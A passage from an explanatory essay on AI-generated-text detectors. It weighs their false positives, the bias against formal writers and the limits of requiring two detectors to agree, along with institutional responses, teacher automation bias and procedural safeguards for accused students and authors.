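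Choosing the groups is hard too. Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that the writers at greatest risk from several public detectors are fluent native speakers who write formally, a group that no student database records. One detector flagged 69% of formal student essays when set to catch 90% of text from AI models it had not trained on. Calibrating a detector on such essays cut the share flagged from 68% to 42%, but aggressive training could raise another group's share to as much as 80%.

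Smirnov concludes that this is inherent in detecting text from new models. The proof assumes that a detector's results on human writing depend on one property, roughly how typical the prose is. That may hold for the public detectors in the study, but the best commercial ones have caught over 90% of AI text in outside tests while flagging almost no human prose. They could still have a smaller bias against formal writers, which a university could check for by running them on old essays.

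### Why a second detector adds less than it seems to

A school that acts only when two detectors agree may still make far more false accusations than it expects, because both detectors can wrongly flag the same style of writing. If each has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of honest essays. But suppose 2% of honest essays have a style that each detector independently flags half the time, and neither flags any other honest essay. Each still has a 1% false positive rate, but both flag 0.5% of honest essays, 50 times as many. The 18 English-test essays that all seven early detectors flagged probably had such a style.

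Some pairs of detectors do err independently, as Binoculars and open Pangram did on old web pages. But requiring agreement lets more AI text through. Visokay and colleagues found that each of these two detectors caught about 72% of AI text from the RAID benchmark, while requiring both to agree caught only 58%.

Image detectors show the same trade-off in a more extreme form. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), at least one of three detectors wrongly flagged 20.7% of real images, while at least two did so for only 1.7%. In a smaller test, requiring agreement between the two least similar detectors removed every false positive, but that pair caught 7.5% of AI images. The 20.7% rate also illustrates the risk when an instructor tries one tool after another until one flags an essay.

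ETS recommends using more than one detector and checking other evidence, such as keystroke data or a recording of the writing process. The other evidence is usually more valuable because two detectors may both misread a formal style, which doesn't affect evidence such as a dated series of drafts.

### Refusing to use detectors as evidence

Institutions disagree about what a flag should lead to. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. The university had reportedly run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year, so the company's false positive rate of about 1% implied some 750 false flags. That is an upper estimate, since it treats every paper as human-written, but it shows why a large university may find even a small rate unacceptable. Northern Illinois University makes a similar calculation for American first-year students. If 2.235 million students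 write 10 essays each, a 1% rate would produce about 223,500 false flags a year.

These totals depend on the error rate, which now seems to be well below 1% for the best detectors. The University of Kentucky raises an objection that applies even to very accurate detectors. A similarity checker can show the passage a student copied, but nobody can check an AI score against a source, so an honest student has nothing specific to rebut.

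Banning detectors doesn't end accusations, however, because instructors can still accuse a student when an essay doesn't sound like that student. A ban protects students only if the university also refuses to punish them based on an instructor's impression.

### Using a flag to open a conversation

A more common position is that a flag can start an inquiry but can't settle it. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, a Turnitin vice-president says detection should begin a conversation between teacher and student. Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20% and accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives under 1%. Do wants universities to publish the false positive rate they assume. The law firm Steptoe advises American universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. The ombudsman for England and Wales also expects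 universities to look for other evidence and puts the burden of proof on them.

In 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, refused to decide whether peer reviews were AI-written on detector output alone, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). It asked authors to look for further evidence, such as invented claims. The article points out a weakness in relying on authors, who have little reason to report an AI-written review that favours them.

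The cost rule supports this approach, because a question does much less harm than a penalty and so needs much weaker evidence. But the question has to do little harm to the person who faces it, and a public inquiry can damage a writer's reputation even if it finds nothing. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that the review had reached no conclusion when they wrote.

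A private flag can also do harm by changing how a teacher reads the work. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with one of four invented detection reports. The reports listed the share of AI-generated text as either 7% or 87%, and some highlighted four conventional sentences in red.

| Invented report | Average mark out of 100 |
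|---|---|
| 7% AI, no highlighting | 73 |
| 7% AI, red highlighting | 72 |
| 87% AI, no highlighting | 61 |
| 87% AI, red highlighting | 52 |

Teachers who believed the report might reasonably have marked the paper down for originality. But they also gave it lower ratings for logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. The experiment used one paper in Chinese and an extreme contrast between scores, the marks had no consequences, and only 7.5% of the teachers had used such tools before. The effect in real marking may therefore be smaller. Still, a university could easily avoid much of the problem by having teachers mark the work before they open the report.

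### Letting a strict score decide

The case for acting on a score alone is that investigation also burdens people, often ones who did nothing wrong. Reviewing the 178 position papers that NeurIPS rejected would have taken more than 2,100 hours if each paper had three unpaid reviewers who spent four hours on it. A mistake also does less harm to a rejected author than to an expelled student.

The conference's early figures allow a rough check against the cost rule. NeurIPS found that 28.2% of submissions had the maximum Pangram score. It cited audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1%, and noted that Pangram had classed only 1% of accepted ICLR papers as AI-generated. If the actual false positive rate for position papers were 1%, about 96% of the flags would be correct. At 0.1%, more than 99% would be. Both figures meet the cost rule if a wrongful rejection is 10 times as bad as a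 miss, but only the second does if it's 99 times as bad. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that an author broke the conference's policy, which allowed some AI editing.

A fixed score also treats everyone alike, whereas the outcome of a conversation may depend on the teacher's mood or the student's confidence. But a mistake about an unusual style then affects everyone who writes that way. Among regulators, China comes closest to this position, with the "suspected" label described earlier.

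### Changing the task

Some educators would rather set work whose authorship is not in doubt. *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* argues that even a detector that caught every cheat would leave the main problem unsolved, because an essay is a poor measure of learning if a chatbot can write a passing one without the student learning anything. Steptoe suggests supervised writing, oral exams, work in several drafts and tasks that require personal engagement. Steptoe also notes that sales of "blue books", the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, have risen significantly.

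A supervised exam removes most of the need for a detector, but it tests different skills. Students can't do weeks of research in an exam hall, and those who write slowly by hand or in a second language may do worse than they would at home. Ten-minute oral exams for 300 students take 50 hours. Conferences, publishers and websites usually can't supervise anyone.

### Comparing the safeguards

Safeguards can reduce *C*_false in the cost rule. If a welfare office keeps paying a claimant while it investigates, a mistaken flag causes the claimant some lost time and worry but not the loss of a month's food, so the office can act on weaker evidence. Safeguards differ in which mistakes they can correct.

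**Notice** gives the accused person time to find drafts or witnesses, and every other safeguard depends on it. The Minnesota student had detailed notice of the allegations, but a website visitor blocked because of a hidden bot score normally gets no useful notice.

**Access to the evidence** lets an accused person challenge it. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes a course whose students could see Turnitin's similarity score on the landing page but not its AI score. Showing students the AI score before they submit would also let cheats revise until the score fell. Showing it after an accusation avoids most of that risk. The score means little by itself, so the student also needs the detector's name and version, its threshold and its measured error rate on similar writing.

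Having a person decide helps if that person has evidence the software lacked. Someone who sees only the essay and a red-highlighted report may add little, as the experiment by Du and colleagues suggests.

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but only for people who file one. If half of those wrongly penalised appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, 60% of the wrongful penalties still stand. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal, and Steptoe advises letting students challenge the detector's reliability.

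**Another way to pass** can help someone who has no proof of their innocence. A student without drafts could discuss the essay or write a new one under supervision, and a website visitor who fails a puzzle could confirm an email address. This works best soon after the original task, before the student forgets the details. An honest student may still fail an interview because of anxiety, so a university would need to offer more than one alternative.
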